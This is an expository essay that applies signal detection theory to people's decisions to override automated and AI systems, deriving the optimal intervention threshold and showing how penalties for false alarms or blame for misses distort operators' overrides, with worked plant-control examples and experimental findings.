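# Override decisions as signal detection, and the penalty for false alarms

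## What an override decision is and how signal detection describes it

An override is a person's decision to stop, reverse, take over from or reject the output of an automated system. The operator is whoever watches the system and has the authority to override it. Operators rarely know for certain that a system is failing, because their evidence, such as a gauge, an odd output or a warning light, is noisy. Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on noisy evidence. It treats separately how well the evidence distinguishes a failing system from a sound one and how much evidence the operator requires before acting. Everyday talk about good and bad operators mixes the two.

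In an invented example that the arithmetic below also uses, a control-room operator at a chemical plant oversees an automatic controller that heats a vessel to a set temperature. Some overshoot is normal, but the temperature is now 6 degrees past the set point. This could be an ordinary swing or a stuck valve that the controller cannot close. If the operator presses stop, she loses the batch. If she leaves the controller alone and the valve is stuck, she may lose the vessel. Her choice and the true state of the controller give four possible outcomes.

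| | The system is failing | The system is working properly |
|---|---|---|
| The operator overrides | Needed override (hit) | Unnecessary override (the operator's false alarm) |
| The operator leaves it alone | Missed override (miss) | Justified restraint (correct rejection) |

The textbook name for the last cell, "correct rejection", is confusing here because the only thing the operator has rejected is the idea that something is wrong.

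### Two kinds of override

The plant operator takes over from a system that is acting. Other operators receive a recommendation or a warning and must decide whether to reject it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, lists the two powers separately. One point covers deciding to disregard, override or reverse an output, and the next covers interrupting the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The human-oversight duties for standalone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Lawyers draw a similar line between a human "in the loop", who approves outputs, and a human "on the loop", who monitors a running process and can step in. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg used those terms in a talk that Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

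The four outcomes apply to both kinds only once the "signal", the thing to detect, is defined. For an override, the signal is always a failure of the automated system. With a warning, that system is the warning system, so the signal is a false alert, meaning a warning when nothing is wrong.

| What the operator faces | Signal | Needed override | Unnecessary override | Missed override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
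| A controller that is acting | The controller is failing | Stopping a failing controller | Stopping a sound one | Letting a failing one run |
| A recommendation | The recommendation is wrong | Rejecting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Following wrong advice |
| A warning | The warning is a false alert | Dismissing a false alert | Dismissing a true warning | Acting on a false alert |

In the last row, contrary to the usual intuition, an unnecessary override is the worse mistake. An unnecessary override at the plant wastes a batch, whereas an operator who unnecessarily overrides a fire alarm has ignored a fire. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rejected a missile warning in 1983, also belongs in this row. Advice such as "operators should override more readily" therefore means little unless we know which row describes the operator's situation.

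Published studies define a hit differently, so the same statistic can have opposite meanings. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied language models that review other models' recommendations, and counted the rejection of a flawed recommendation as a hit. A lower threshold there means the reviewer rejects more. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave people word puzzles with AI help, and counted correctly finding a theme in the words as a hit. A lower threshold there means the person says more readily that a theme is present. This is not an override threshold, because the AI may have recommended either answer.

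Even within one task, the signal can be defined as either a wrong output or a broken system. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's recommendation. The experimenters lowered the AI's reliability from 90% in the first ten trials to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. Participants caught many of the wrong outputs. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, 58% of their judgments were needed overrides and 42% were missed ones. But most participants missed the broken system, and only 12.5% reported afterwards, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable. Participants also made the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. In the first block the AI was right 90% of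 the time and the participants 81%, so at least 8 or 9 in every 100 of their judgments must have been errors of this kind.

### Evidence, sensitivity and threshold

Engineers developed signal detection theory in 1954 to measure how well electronic receivers pick noisy radio signals out of the background, and psychologists extended it to human observers the same year. David Green and John Swets set out the modified theory in a 1966 book. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) credits the book with leading to the theory's wide use in psychology.

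Suppose the plant operator's only evidence is the overshoot in degrees. When the controller is sound, overshoots follow a normal curve with a mean of 4 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. When the valve is stuck, the curve has the same standard deviation but a mean of 7 degrees. The two curves overlap, so tonight's overshoot of 6 degrees could have come from either condition.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

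d′ = (7 − 4) / 2 = 1.5

At a d′ of 0 the curves would coincide and no amount of care would help her.

The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable a reading is if the system is failing than if it is sound. It is the height of the failing curve at that reading divided by the height of the sound curve. For two normal curves of equal width,

likelihood ratio = exp[d′ × (z − d′/2)]

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds the sound average. Tonight's reading has z = 1, which gives a ratio of about 1.5. This does not make a stuck valve more likely than not. The odds of that also depend on the base rate, the share of cases in which the valve is in fact stuck, and valves may stick very rarely.

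Her threshold, or criterion, is the overshoot at which she presses stop. She could put it anywhere, and the normal curves give the consequences.

| Threshold (degrees of overshoot) | Likelihood ratio there | Needed overrides, share of failures | Missed overrides, share of failures | Unnecessary overrides, share of sound cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.32 | 93% | 7% | 50% |
| 5.5 | 1.0 | 77% | 23% | 23% |
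| 7.0 | 3.1 | 50% | 50% | 7% |
| 8.5 | 9.5 | 23% | 77% | 1% |

Each step down the table means fewer unnecessary overrides but more missed failures. An operator who waits for 8.5 degrees sees exactly what the operator in the top row sees, but she misses three failures in four, and a manager might well conclude that she is not paying attention. The best row depends on the base rate and the cost of each outcome, and the next section derives the formula.

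The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of needed overrides against the share of unnecessary ones across all possible thresholds. Its name comes from the radio work. When d′ = 0, the curve is a straight diagonal. As d′ increases, it bows further towards the corner where the operator catches every failure and never intervenes unnecessarily. Changing her threshold moves her along one curve, and the slope at her position equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold.

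She needs better evidence to get onto a higher curve, because changing her threshold can lower one error rate only by raising the other. Suppose she also has a pressure gauge that is as informative as the thermometer and whose noise is unrelated to the thermometer's. Together, the two have a d′ of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1. If she now intervenes whenever the combined likelihood ratio exceeds 1, her rates of missed failures and unnecessary overrides both fall from 23% to 14%.

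Researchers usually cannot see the curves and have to work backwards from counts. If H is the share of failures that the operator overrides and F the share of sound cases, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve. The number c locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages: positive for an operator reluctant to override, negative for a ready one. Both formulas need both H and F. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment no recommendation was correct, so there was no F. The 58% alone cannot show whether participants heard the errors or had merely grown suspicious of everything.

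In experiments, c can shift without a clear change in d′. Among the 290 people whom Benk and Miller tested, an AI recommendation lowered c by between 0.19 and 0.34 compared with having no AI, depending on how the interface presented it. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. However, each person judged only ten puzzles in each of two phases, so the estimates of d′ are coarse and the study could have missed a modest change in sensitivity. Chen and colleagues report a larger shift. Their five model reviewers caught at least 99% of planted errors whatever the format, but when the recommendation came with a longer account of the checks behind it, the most susceptible reviewer went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. An accuracy score alone would not show that the additional mistakes were false rejections. Because hits were already near their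 maximum, the experiment is stronger evidence that false rejections rose than that sensitivity stayed the same.

### Monitoring and intervening

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. Laws and ethics guidelines call for "effective" oversight but give little detail about what makes it effective. The paper argues that it depends on reliably detecting errors, which in turn depends on the overseer's sensitivity and response bias, the tendency to report an error given the evidence perceived. Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either one. The argument is conceptual, but it implies that two review teams that each catch few errors may need different remedies. Better information will help a team that cannot tell good outputs from bad, but it will do much less for a team that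 can tell and doesn't report the errors.

They use "error" for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, which makes the signal harder to define. Unlike the accuracy of a diagnosis, the fairness of a hiring decision depends on a standard that somebody has to choose first. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether an overseer at a firm using a hiring system is bound by minimum selection rates for minority groups that the system's builder wrote into its documentation. If she is not, the same override can be necessary by her standard and unnecessary by the builder's, so her d′ has no definite value until somebody decides which standard applies.

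*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. It treats monitoring and intervention as separate processes with separate preconditions. Monitoring is the signal detection task. It requires that the relevant cues be available and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, she must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible given the effort, expense, possible damage to reputation, and risk of doing harm by intervening wrongly. In the paper's radiology example, the AI flags suspected bleeding on a head scan. The radiologist monitors for false positives and negatives, judges whether an inaccurate output endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report.

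The separation matters because a missed override looks the same from outside whatever its cause. The radiologist may have seen nothing wrong, seen something but wanted more evidence, or been sure but lacked the authority to change the report. Only the first two are matters of sensitivity and threshold. The framework does not fully separate these causes, because it puts "perceived costs of errors and interventions" under interpretation but willingness and reputational cost under intervention. An operator's fear of being blamed for an unnecessary override could fall under either. Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, where it helped expose unclear responsibilities. This tests its usefulness as a checklist but does not show how often each kind of breakdown occurs.

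Douer and Meyer (2018) point out in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that a person may have the power to override any decision a system makes and still hardly change the probabilities of the outcomes.

### What the model assumes

The plant operator knew both curves. Real operators may have watched thousands of hours of normal running without seeing one failure of the kind they now face, so their failing curve is largely a guess, and so is the likelihood ratio. The curves can also move, as they did for the physicians whose AI got worse from block to block. Douer and Meyer state the same limits for their own model, which assumes full knowledge of the human and the machine, assumes that their characteristics stay constant, and ignores time.

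Her two curves also had the same width. This equal-variance normal model is the basic version of the theory, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses it to predict how much a person contributes alongside a decision aid. But machines often fail in more ways than they work, so the failing curve may be wider. If its standard deviation doubles to 4 degrees, a reading 2 degrees below the vessel's set point becomes about 3.6 times as probable under a failure as under sound control. A single cut-off on overshoot is then no longer the best rule, because very low readings should also lead to an override. The d′ computed from one pair of rates also changes when the threshold moves.

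The model also assumes two clear-cut states of the world and one yes-or-no answer. In air traffic control, the states are less distinct. Parasuraman and colleagues use the rule that a conflict exists when two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller with many aircraft climbing and descending may treat a pair 8 miles apart as urgent, yet be untroubled by a pair 6 miles apart in level cruise. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore let an event be a signal to some degree between 0 and 1, and grade the response in the same way. Graded responses are common in practice. The plant operator, for example, could lower the heat or call a colleague before she stops anything.

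Lastly, she had to decide from a single reading. Most operators can look again, and Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as accumulating evidence until it warrants intervention. If successive readings are independent, d′ grows with the square root of their number, so four readings would double hers to 3.0 and reduce both error rates at the midpoint to about 7%. She does not have to fix the number of readings in advance. In the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test, the observer multiplies the likelihood ratios as readings come in and compares the product with two thresholds. She overrides if it rises above the upper threshold, decides not to override if it falls below the lower one, and keeps watching while it is in between. Thresholds of 19 and 1/19 hold each error rate to about 5%. With her thermometer, she would reach one of them after fewer than four readings on average, whereas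 a fixed sample would need five.

The one-shot model leaves out the risk of waiting. If the valve is stuck, the vessel keeps heating while she collects readings, and an override that would have worked at the second reading may come too late at the fourth. As a deadline approaches, the two thresholds should move closer together, because she will have to choose by then. The option to wait also makes real operators harder to score. Somebody who records only whether she had pressed stop by a given minute will count a decision still in progress as a missed override, and so overestimate her threshold.

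## The best threshold for intervening and how a penalty moves it

The optimal threshold, β*, is the likelihood ratio above which overriding has a higher expected value than not overriding. It depends on how often valves stick and what each of the four outcomes is worth to the plant operator.

### Deriving β*

Let p be the probability that the system is failing, given everything the operator has seen. Four more letters stand for the payoffs:

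- N, the value of a needed override
- M, the cost of a missed override
- R, the value of correctly leaving a sound system alone
- U, the cost of an unnecessary override

If she overrides, she gains N with probability p and loses U with probability 1 − p. If she leaves the system alone, she gains R with probability 1 − p and loses M with probability p. The expected values are therefore

overriding: pN − (1 − p)U

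leaving it alone: (1 − p)R − pM

Overriding is better when the first exceeds the second. Collecting the terms in p on one side and the terms in 1 − p on the other gives

p(N + M) > (1 − p)(R + U)

and, after dividing,

p / (1 − p) > (R + U) / (N + M)

The left-hand side is the odds that the system is failing. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before she looked multiplied by the likelihood ratio of what she saw:

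p / (1 − p) = [P(failing) / P(sound)] × likelihood ratio

Substituting this and moving the base rate to the right leaves the rule she needs. She should override when

likelihood ratio > [P(sound) / P(failing)] × [(R + U) / (N + M)] = β*

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same rule for an ideal observer in a laboratory task.

The first factor is the odds against a failure. If 1 case in 100 is a failure, this factor is 99, so rare failures call for strong evidence. The second factor is the payoff ratio, which is how much better off she is leaving a sound system alone than overriding it, divided by how much better off she is overriding a failing system than leaving it alone. In the fire-alarm case, U is very large, and anyone would want a high β*.

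The payoffs affect β* only through these two differences. If the plant paid operators a bonus whenever a valve stuck, whether or not they intervened, N would rise and M would fall by the same amount, and β* would not change. Doubling all four payoffs would not change it either.

Sensitivity does not appear in β* at all. It determines how often the evidence is strong enough to pass β*, and where on the gauge the threshold lies. With two normal curves of equal width, the threshold lies

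z = d′/2 + (ln β*) / d′

standard deviations above the sound average. The share of failures she catches is then Φ(d′ − z), and the share of sound cases she interrupts is Φ(−z), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve lying below x.

### The plant operator's best threshold

Suppose better instruments have narrowed both of the operator's curves from a standard deviation of 2 degrees to 1.5. The averages are still 4 degrees for a sound controller and 7 for a stuck valve, so d′ is now 2. Of the overshoots she has to judge, 1% come from a stuck valve. A missed failure costs 100, an unnecessary override costs 1, and both correct outcomes are worth 0. Then

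β* = (0.99 / 0.01) × (1 / 100) = 0.99

The rarity of failures and the seriousness of missing one almost exactly cancel, so her threshold is just under 5.5 degrees, the midpoint between the averages. At that threshold, she catches 84% of failures and interrupts 16% of sound runs.

A reading of 5.5 degrees makes the result easy to check. It is equally probable whether or not the valve is stuck, so the chance of a stuck valve is still 1%. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1 from leaving the controller alone and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 from stopping it. The two are nearly equal, as they should be at the threshold.

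Valuing a needed override at 0 is a simplification, because stopping the controller ruins the batch whether or not the valve is stuck. If a needed override also costs 1, N is −1 and β* becomes 99 × 1/99 = 1, so the simplification hardly matters here. Weather economists also assume that protection costs the same whatever happens next. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, shows that the user should then act whenever the probability of the bad event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. He cites a ratio of 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so a road authority with those costs should grit once the chance of ice passes 12.5%, compared with a break-even probability of 1% for the plant operator.

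Of 10,000 cases, 100 are stuck valves and 9,900 are sound controllers. The operator misses about 16 of the failures, at a cost of about 1,570, and interrupts about 1,580 sound runs, at a cost of about 1,580. The total is roughly 3,160. Without the right to override, all 100 failures would continue unchecked and cost 10,000, so the right saves the organization about 6,840.

This excellent operator makes about 1,670 overrides, of which only 84 are needed, so 95% are unnecessary. At these costs, it would still be a mistake for her to override less often, though a plant manager who sees nineteen wasted batches for every vessel saved may well want her to.

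### A penalty that falls on the operator

So far the payoffs could have been the operator's or the organization's. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, make the simplifying assumption that the operator and the overall system have the same payoffs. Douer and Meyer similarly give the human and the automated module the same costs and values. These assumptions suit their purpose of finding the best that a person and a machine can do together, but a false-alarm penalty makes the operator's payoffs differ from the organization's.

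Suppose the organization's costs stay at 100 and 1, but each unnecessary override costs the operator 10, perhaps because she faces an awkward meeting as well as her share of the lost batch. Her payoff ratio is then 10/100 and her own β* is 9.9. If each unnecessary override costs her 100, her β* is 99. In both cases she reads the same gauges equally well and still makes the choice with the higher expected value for herself.

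| Operator's cost of an unnecessary override | Her β* | Overshoot at which she stops | Failures caught | Sound runs interrupted | Organization's loss per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the organization's) | 0.99 | 5.5 degrees | 84% | 16% | 3,160 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 7.2 degrees | 44% | 1.6% | 5,740 |
| 100 | 99 | 8.9 degrees | 10% | 0.05% | 9,030 |
| Nobody may override | – | – | 0% | 0% | 10,000 |

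The last column counts only the organization's costs and excludes the operator's personal cost. When a personal cost of 10 makes her more reluctant to intervene, the organization wastes about 160 batches instead of 1,580, but it misses 40 more failures, each of which costs as much as 100 batches.

The surviving value of an override right is the saving it brings when a penalised operator holds it, divided by the saving it would bring if she decided by the organization's costs. In the example, the full saving is 10,000 − 3,160 = 6,840. Although her formal authority stays the same, a personal cost of 10 reduces the saving to about 4,260, or 62% of the full amount, and a personal cost of 100 reduces it to about 970, or 14%.

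Richardson rates forecasts with a similar fraction, but he divides by the saving from a perfect forecast. Even an unpenalised operator with a d′ of 2 falls well short of that saving, so using it here would mix the effect of the penalty with the effect of poor evidence. Dividing by the most she could save with the same gauges separates the two.

Common performance measures improve even as the right to override loses its value. When her personal penalty for a false alarm is 100, about two-thirds of her overrides are needed, up from 5%. The share of all her decisions that are correct rises from 84% to 99%, but someone who never overrides would also score 99%. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a memory-test example in which two people with the same d′ of about 2 score 84% and 74% correct, only because the second says yes more readily. The distortion is larger when failures are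 rare, because sound cases then make up nearly the whole score.

A penalty for false alarms moves the threshold further when the operator's evidence is weaker. Taking logarithms turns the product in β* into a sum, so base rate and payoffs have additive effects on the threshold's position, as Landy notes. Each tenfold increase in the operator's cost of a false alarm therefore moves the threshold by (ln 10)/d′, or 2.3/d′ standard deviations, whatever the base rate. That is 1.15 standard deviations when d′ is 2 and 2.3 when d′ is 1. An operator with weak evidence needs a much more extreme reading before the likelihood ratio is high enough to intervene.

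| Sensitivity | Full saving per 10,000 cases | Surviving value at a personal cost of 10 | Surviving value at a personal cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 3,860 | 9% | practically 0% |
| d′ = 2 | 6,840 | 62% | 14% |
| d′ = 3 | 8,670 | 87% | 56% |

A penalty can also reverse the choice between a person and a machine. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose comparing the two by expected value, using each one's rates of misses and false alarms together with the base rate and the costs and benefits. They assume those costs and benefits are the same whether a person or a machine does the job. Suppose the plant could install an automatic cut-out with a d′ of only 1, set at the organization's threshold. The cut-out would lose about 6,140 per 10,000 cases, nearly twice as much as the unpenalised operator and slightly more than the operator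 with a personal cost of 10. But it would lose far less than the operator with a personal cost of 100, although her evidence is much better. A comparison based on her d′ and the assumption that she shared the organization's costs would wrongly favour her over the cut-out.

### When never overriding is the best policy

An operator should never override if even the strongest evidence she could receive has a likelihood ratio below her β*. With normal curves, the ratio keeps rising as readings get more extreme, so some readings will always justify an override, but they can be so rare that an observer couldn't distinguish her from someone who never intervenes. With a d′ of 1 and a personal cost of 100, she would catch about 2 in every 100,000 failures. If one case in a hundred is a failure, she would make one needed override in nearly five million cases.

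In practice, there is often a limit to how strong the evidence can be. Suppose the operator has no thermometer, only a warning lamp that lights in 90% of failures and in 10% of sound cases. A lit lamp has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is the strongest evidence she can get. At the organization's β* of 0.99, she should stop the controller whenever the lamp is lit, but at a β* of 9.9 she should never stop it, because even a lit lamp falls below the threshold.

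The same comparison can be made with probabilities. Because failures are rare, a lit lamp raises the chance of a stuck valve from 1% to only 8.3%. If her loss from an unnecessary override is 1, overriding is the better choice when that chance is above 1/101, or about 1%. If her loss is 10, the threshold rises to 10/110, or about 9.1%, so she does best to ignore the lamp every time, even if she gives its signal exactly the weight it deserves.

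The lamp operator's behaviour changes all at once. With a personal cost of 9, she responds to every lit lamp, the organization loses 1,990 per 10,000 cases, and the right keeps its full value. At 9.1, just past the tipping point, she responds to none, the loss rises to 10,000, and the right has no value. A tenfold penalty leaves the thermometer operator with 62% of the right's value, because she can still act on extreme readings, which the lamp doesn't have. Yet the lamp is the better instrument by the usual measure, with a d′ of about 2.6 against the thermometer's 2.

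Weather forecasts have the same limitation. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain in a day, issued five days ahead by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in the winter of 2001–02. Users whose protection cost about 0.3 of the loss it would prevent got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts. Users with cost-to-loss ratios above 0.6 or below 0.2 did no better than by always protecting or never protecting. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose a threshold to suit their own costs. An operator with a graded reading can also choose a threshold, at least until the penalty becomes very large.

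A second source of evidence can make the lamp useful again. Meyer and Kuchar show that a person who receives an alert should divide the threshold she applies to her own observations by the alert's likelihood ratio. If the operator has her thermometer as well as the lamp, and the thermometer's noise is unrelated to the lamp's errors, then at a personal cost of 10 a lit lamp lowers the ratio she needs from the thermometer from 9.9 to 1.1, and a dark lamp raises it to 89. She now catches about 76% of failures, the organization loses about 2,580, and 86% of the right's value survives, compared with none when she had only the lamp. The gain would be smaller if both instruments tended to fail together.

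With some payoffs, the operator does better never to override, however strong the evidence. Dividing by N + M in the derivation assumed that an operator facing a real failure is better off overriding than leaving it alone. If every override, needed or not, brings an inquiry, and she loses more from the inquiry than from a missed failure, then N + M is negative and she does better not to stop even when she is certain the valve is stuck. A smaller loss from each inquiry can still deter her. If she loses 9 each time, the payoff ratio becomes (1 + 9)/(100 − 9) and her β* rises to about 10.9, so the inquiry deters her slightly more than a personal loss of 10 for unnecessary overrides alone.

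She may also stop looking. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. Working it out costs effort whether or not she gets it right. A fully informed and rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

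So she may defer to an AI that she knows to be less accurate than she is. In the baseline condition of their image-labelling experiment, a correct answer earned 6 pence. If a wrong answer brings no fine, saving effort worth 0.6 pence is enough to make a person defer even when she is 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI. The effect shrinks as the stakes grow.

Reading the gauge is worth at most what the plant operator gains by being able to act on it. Under the organization's costs, that gain is about two-thirds of a unit per case. A personal cost of 10 for unnecessary overrides reduces it to 0.28, and a personal cost of 100 reduces it to 0.05. If the effort of reading carefully outweighs the gain, her best policy is to leave the controller alone and not look. A penalty for unnecessary overrides can therefore lower her sensitivity as well as shift her threshold, because it weakens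 the monitoring that every override depends on.

### Blaming misses on the machine

An organization can produce the same reluctance without punishing unnecessary overrides. Suppose the inquiry after each missed failure finds fault with the valve or the software, and the operator bears only a tenth of the blame she otherwise would. Her cost of a miss falls from 100 to 10, while an unnecessary override still costs her 1. Her payoff ratio is 1/10, the same as with a tenfold penalty, so her β* is again 9.9. She catches 44% of failures and the organization loses 5,740.

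The two distortions multiply. If she loses 10 for an unnecessary override and also 10 for a miss, her β* is 99 and the right to override keeps only 14% of its value. Neither change may look drastic to the people who made it, and they may work in different departments.

Nobody could tell a tenfold penalty from a tenfold reduction in blame by looking at her overrides alone, but the two give her different incentives to keep watching. Reading the gauge is worth 0.28 per case to her under the penalty, because a missed failure still hurts her, but only about 0.03 under the reduced blame, because she now bears little of the consequences of what happens to the vessel. If watching takes effort, the organization that reduces blame may therefore end up with the less attentive operator.

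Because β* depends on a ratio, rewards can in principle offset a penalty, but they have to be large. To cancel a personal cost of 10 for each unnecessary override, the organization would have to credit the operator with 900 for each needed one, raising N + M tenfold from 100 to 1,000. Removing the extra cost of 9 would restore the same threshold.

### Harsh blame for misses

A penalty for missed failures can instead make the operator too quick to override. Suppose an unnecessary override costs her 1, the same as it costs the organization, but a missed failure costs her 1,000 because she expects to lose her job over it. Her β* falls to 0.099, and she stops the controller at about 3.8 degrees of overshoot, less than a sound controller's average. She catches 98% of failures but interrupts 56% of sound runs. The organization loses about 5,720, almost the same as when its operator was ten times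 too reluctant, but now mainly through wasted batches.

A low threshold does not by itself show that somebody has frightened the operator. Landy's example is an airport baggage screener, for whom a false alarm means a closer search and an annoyed passenger, while a miss could mean a bomb on a plane. Radiologists reading mammograms face a similar imbalance. In both jobs the payoffs lower the best threshold and the rarity of the signal raises it, and the best threshold may still produce a great many unnecessary searches or follow-up tests. Blame is excessive only when it pushes the operator's β* below the value implied by the organization's own payoffs.

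A person who is penalized only for misses has a β* of zero and should override everything. An assessment that counts only the errors a reviewer fails to catch creates this incentive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for tests of AI-assisted work that avoids it by also counting the true statements a candidate changes.

Too much blame for misses can make allowing overrides worse than forbidding them, which a false-alarm penalty cannot do. If a false-alarm penalty sets an operator's threshold too high, she still overrides only on evidence stronger than the organization would require. Her overrides are each worth making on average, and the worst she can do is make none. If blame for misses sets her threshold too low, she adds overrides that lose money on average, and these losses can exceed the gains from her other overrides.

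This is hard to see in the example because failures there are fairly common. Suppose that only 1 case in 1,000 is a failure and the organization's costs are unchanged. If the operator could not override, the organization would lose 1,000 per 10,000 cases. An operator who shared its costs would have a β* of 9.99 and reduce the loss to about 720. An operator who expects a miss to cost her ten times what it costs the organization has a β* of 0.999. She catches 84% of the failures, nearly twice as many as the first operator, but the organization loses about 1,740, so it would do better not to let her override.

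## How people set their thresholds in experiments

When payoffs or base rates change, people usually move their thresholds in the direction that the formula for β* gives, but not as far. Researchers call this "sluggish beta". Meyer and Kuchar describe it in early perception experiments, visual inspection, the reading of dental images, quality control and military target detection. If operators also adjust too little, a false-alarm penalty will distort their overrides less than it would distort a perfect maximiser's.

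### Payoffs and base rates

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, compared changes in payoffs with changes in probabilities in 319 people. On each trial, two squares of dots appeared for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and the participant chose the one with more dots. Sometimes a cue indicated that a correct choice of one side would earn 3 points and a correct choice of the other 1 point. Other times it indicated that one side was three times as likely as the other to have more dots. Participants lost no points for wrong answers. The two cues moved the threshold different distances from neutral, although both should move it equally far, since either gives an ideal observer a β* of 3 for choosing the less rewarded or less likely side.

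| Cue | Median shift in c | Best shift in c | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, shown before the dots | 0.19–0.23 | 0.67–0.69 | 28–34% |
| Reward, shown after the dots | 0.23–0.30 | 0.73–0.74 | 31–41% |
| Base rate, shown before the dots | 0.55–0.58 | 0.76–0.79 | 70–76% |
| Base rate, shown after the dots | 0.67–0.75 | 0.91–0.95 | 74–79% |

People shifted their thresholds about a third of the way to the optimum for rewards and about three quarters of the way for base rates. Measured sensitivity (d′) also dropped slightly under the cues. Zheng and colleagues attribute this drop to noise in the threshold, because a threshold that varies from trial to trial lowers the calculated d′ just as poorer eyesight would.

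The base-rate cue was right on 66% of trials, not the 75% stated in the instructions. Participants shifted their thresholds slightly further than the true figure warranted. They had no feedback after each trial and seem to have believed the instructions, much as an operator might believe a manufacturer's stated failure rate.

Base rates had a weaker effect on the 24 Yale students tested in *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision* (Healy and Kubovy, 1977). Half of them saw five-digit numbers and judged whether each was a man's or a woman's height in tenths of a millimetre. The other half judged whether they had seen each number in an earlier list. The share of men, or of old numbers, switched between 1/2 and 1/4 from block to block. The experimenters announced the share, quizzed the students on it and gave the correct answer after every trial. β should have risen from 1 to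 3 when the share fell to 1/4. In the height task it rose from 1.26 to 1.65, about a quarter of the distance on a logarithmic scale. In the memory task it barely changed (1.36 and 1.35).

Sensitivity was lower in the memory task than in the height task, so Healy and Kubovy ran a second experiment with 36 people and a much harder height task. Its d′ was only 0.41, below the memory task's 0.72, yet people still shifted their threshold reliably there and not in the memory task. Low sensitivity therefore doesn't explain the failure to shift, but lack of practice may explain some of it. In the easier height task, people shifted their thresholds in the wrong direction in the first blocks, but by the last blocks β was 1.12 at the even base rate and 1.88 at the lower one. With 12 people per condition, the figures for single blocks are rough.

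Chia-Fen Chi and Colin Drury studied the question in industrial inspection in *Do People Choose an Optimal Response Criterion in an Inspection Task?* (1998), which later writers on alarms cite as another case of sluggish thresholds. An inspector is in a similar position to the operator, since faults are rare and rejecting good items annoys production workers.

Zheng and colleagues used only rewards as incentives, but *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* tested something closer to a penalty. Participants took recognition tests with little or no memory to guide them, and one kind of error had serious consequences. Someone with no useful evidence should give the safe answer every time. Participants still made the critical error at an average rate of at least 25%, even when they received a reprimand after each one. The results were similar when the error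 cost them their own money. In a third experiment there was no study phase, so nobody could remember anything, yet most participants still relied partly on impressions they knew were worthless. Because the evidence was close to useless by design, these results show a failure to move the threshold. A penalised operator may likewise keep acting on weak evidence when doing so is no longer in her interest.

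### Why thresholds move too little

One proposed cause is probability matching, in which people say "yes" about as often as signals occur. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* describes this early version of the idea as ordinary signal detection with a suboptimal threshold. The plant operator's controller fails in 1% of cases, so she would stop 1% of runs. Even with no penalty for false alarms, she would be far too reluctant to stop runs. With a d′ of 2, her threshold would be 7.7 degrees, where she would catch only 32% of failures, compared with 84% at the best threshold.

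Matching does not fit Zheng and colleagues' results well. A matcher with their participants' typical sensitivity would have shifted c by about 0.42 in response to the base-rate cue, but the participants shifted it by more. A matcher would also have ignored the reward cue, because payoffs play no part in matching.

W. Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil proposed in 1998 that people value accuracy as well as reward, and settle on a threshold between the ones that maximise each. This explains why people adjust more to base rates than to payoffs. Favouring the likelier answer serves both aims, but favouring an answer only because it pays more means giving some answers that are probably wrong. At a typical d′ of 1.6, using the threshold that maximises reward would have cut a participant's accuracy from 79% to 74% when payoffs were unequal. But valuing accuracy can't explain why people also adjusted too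 little to base rates.

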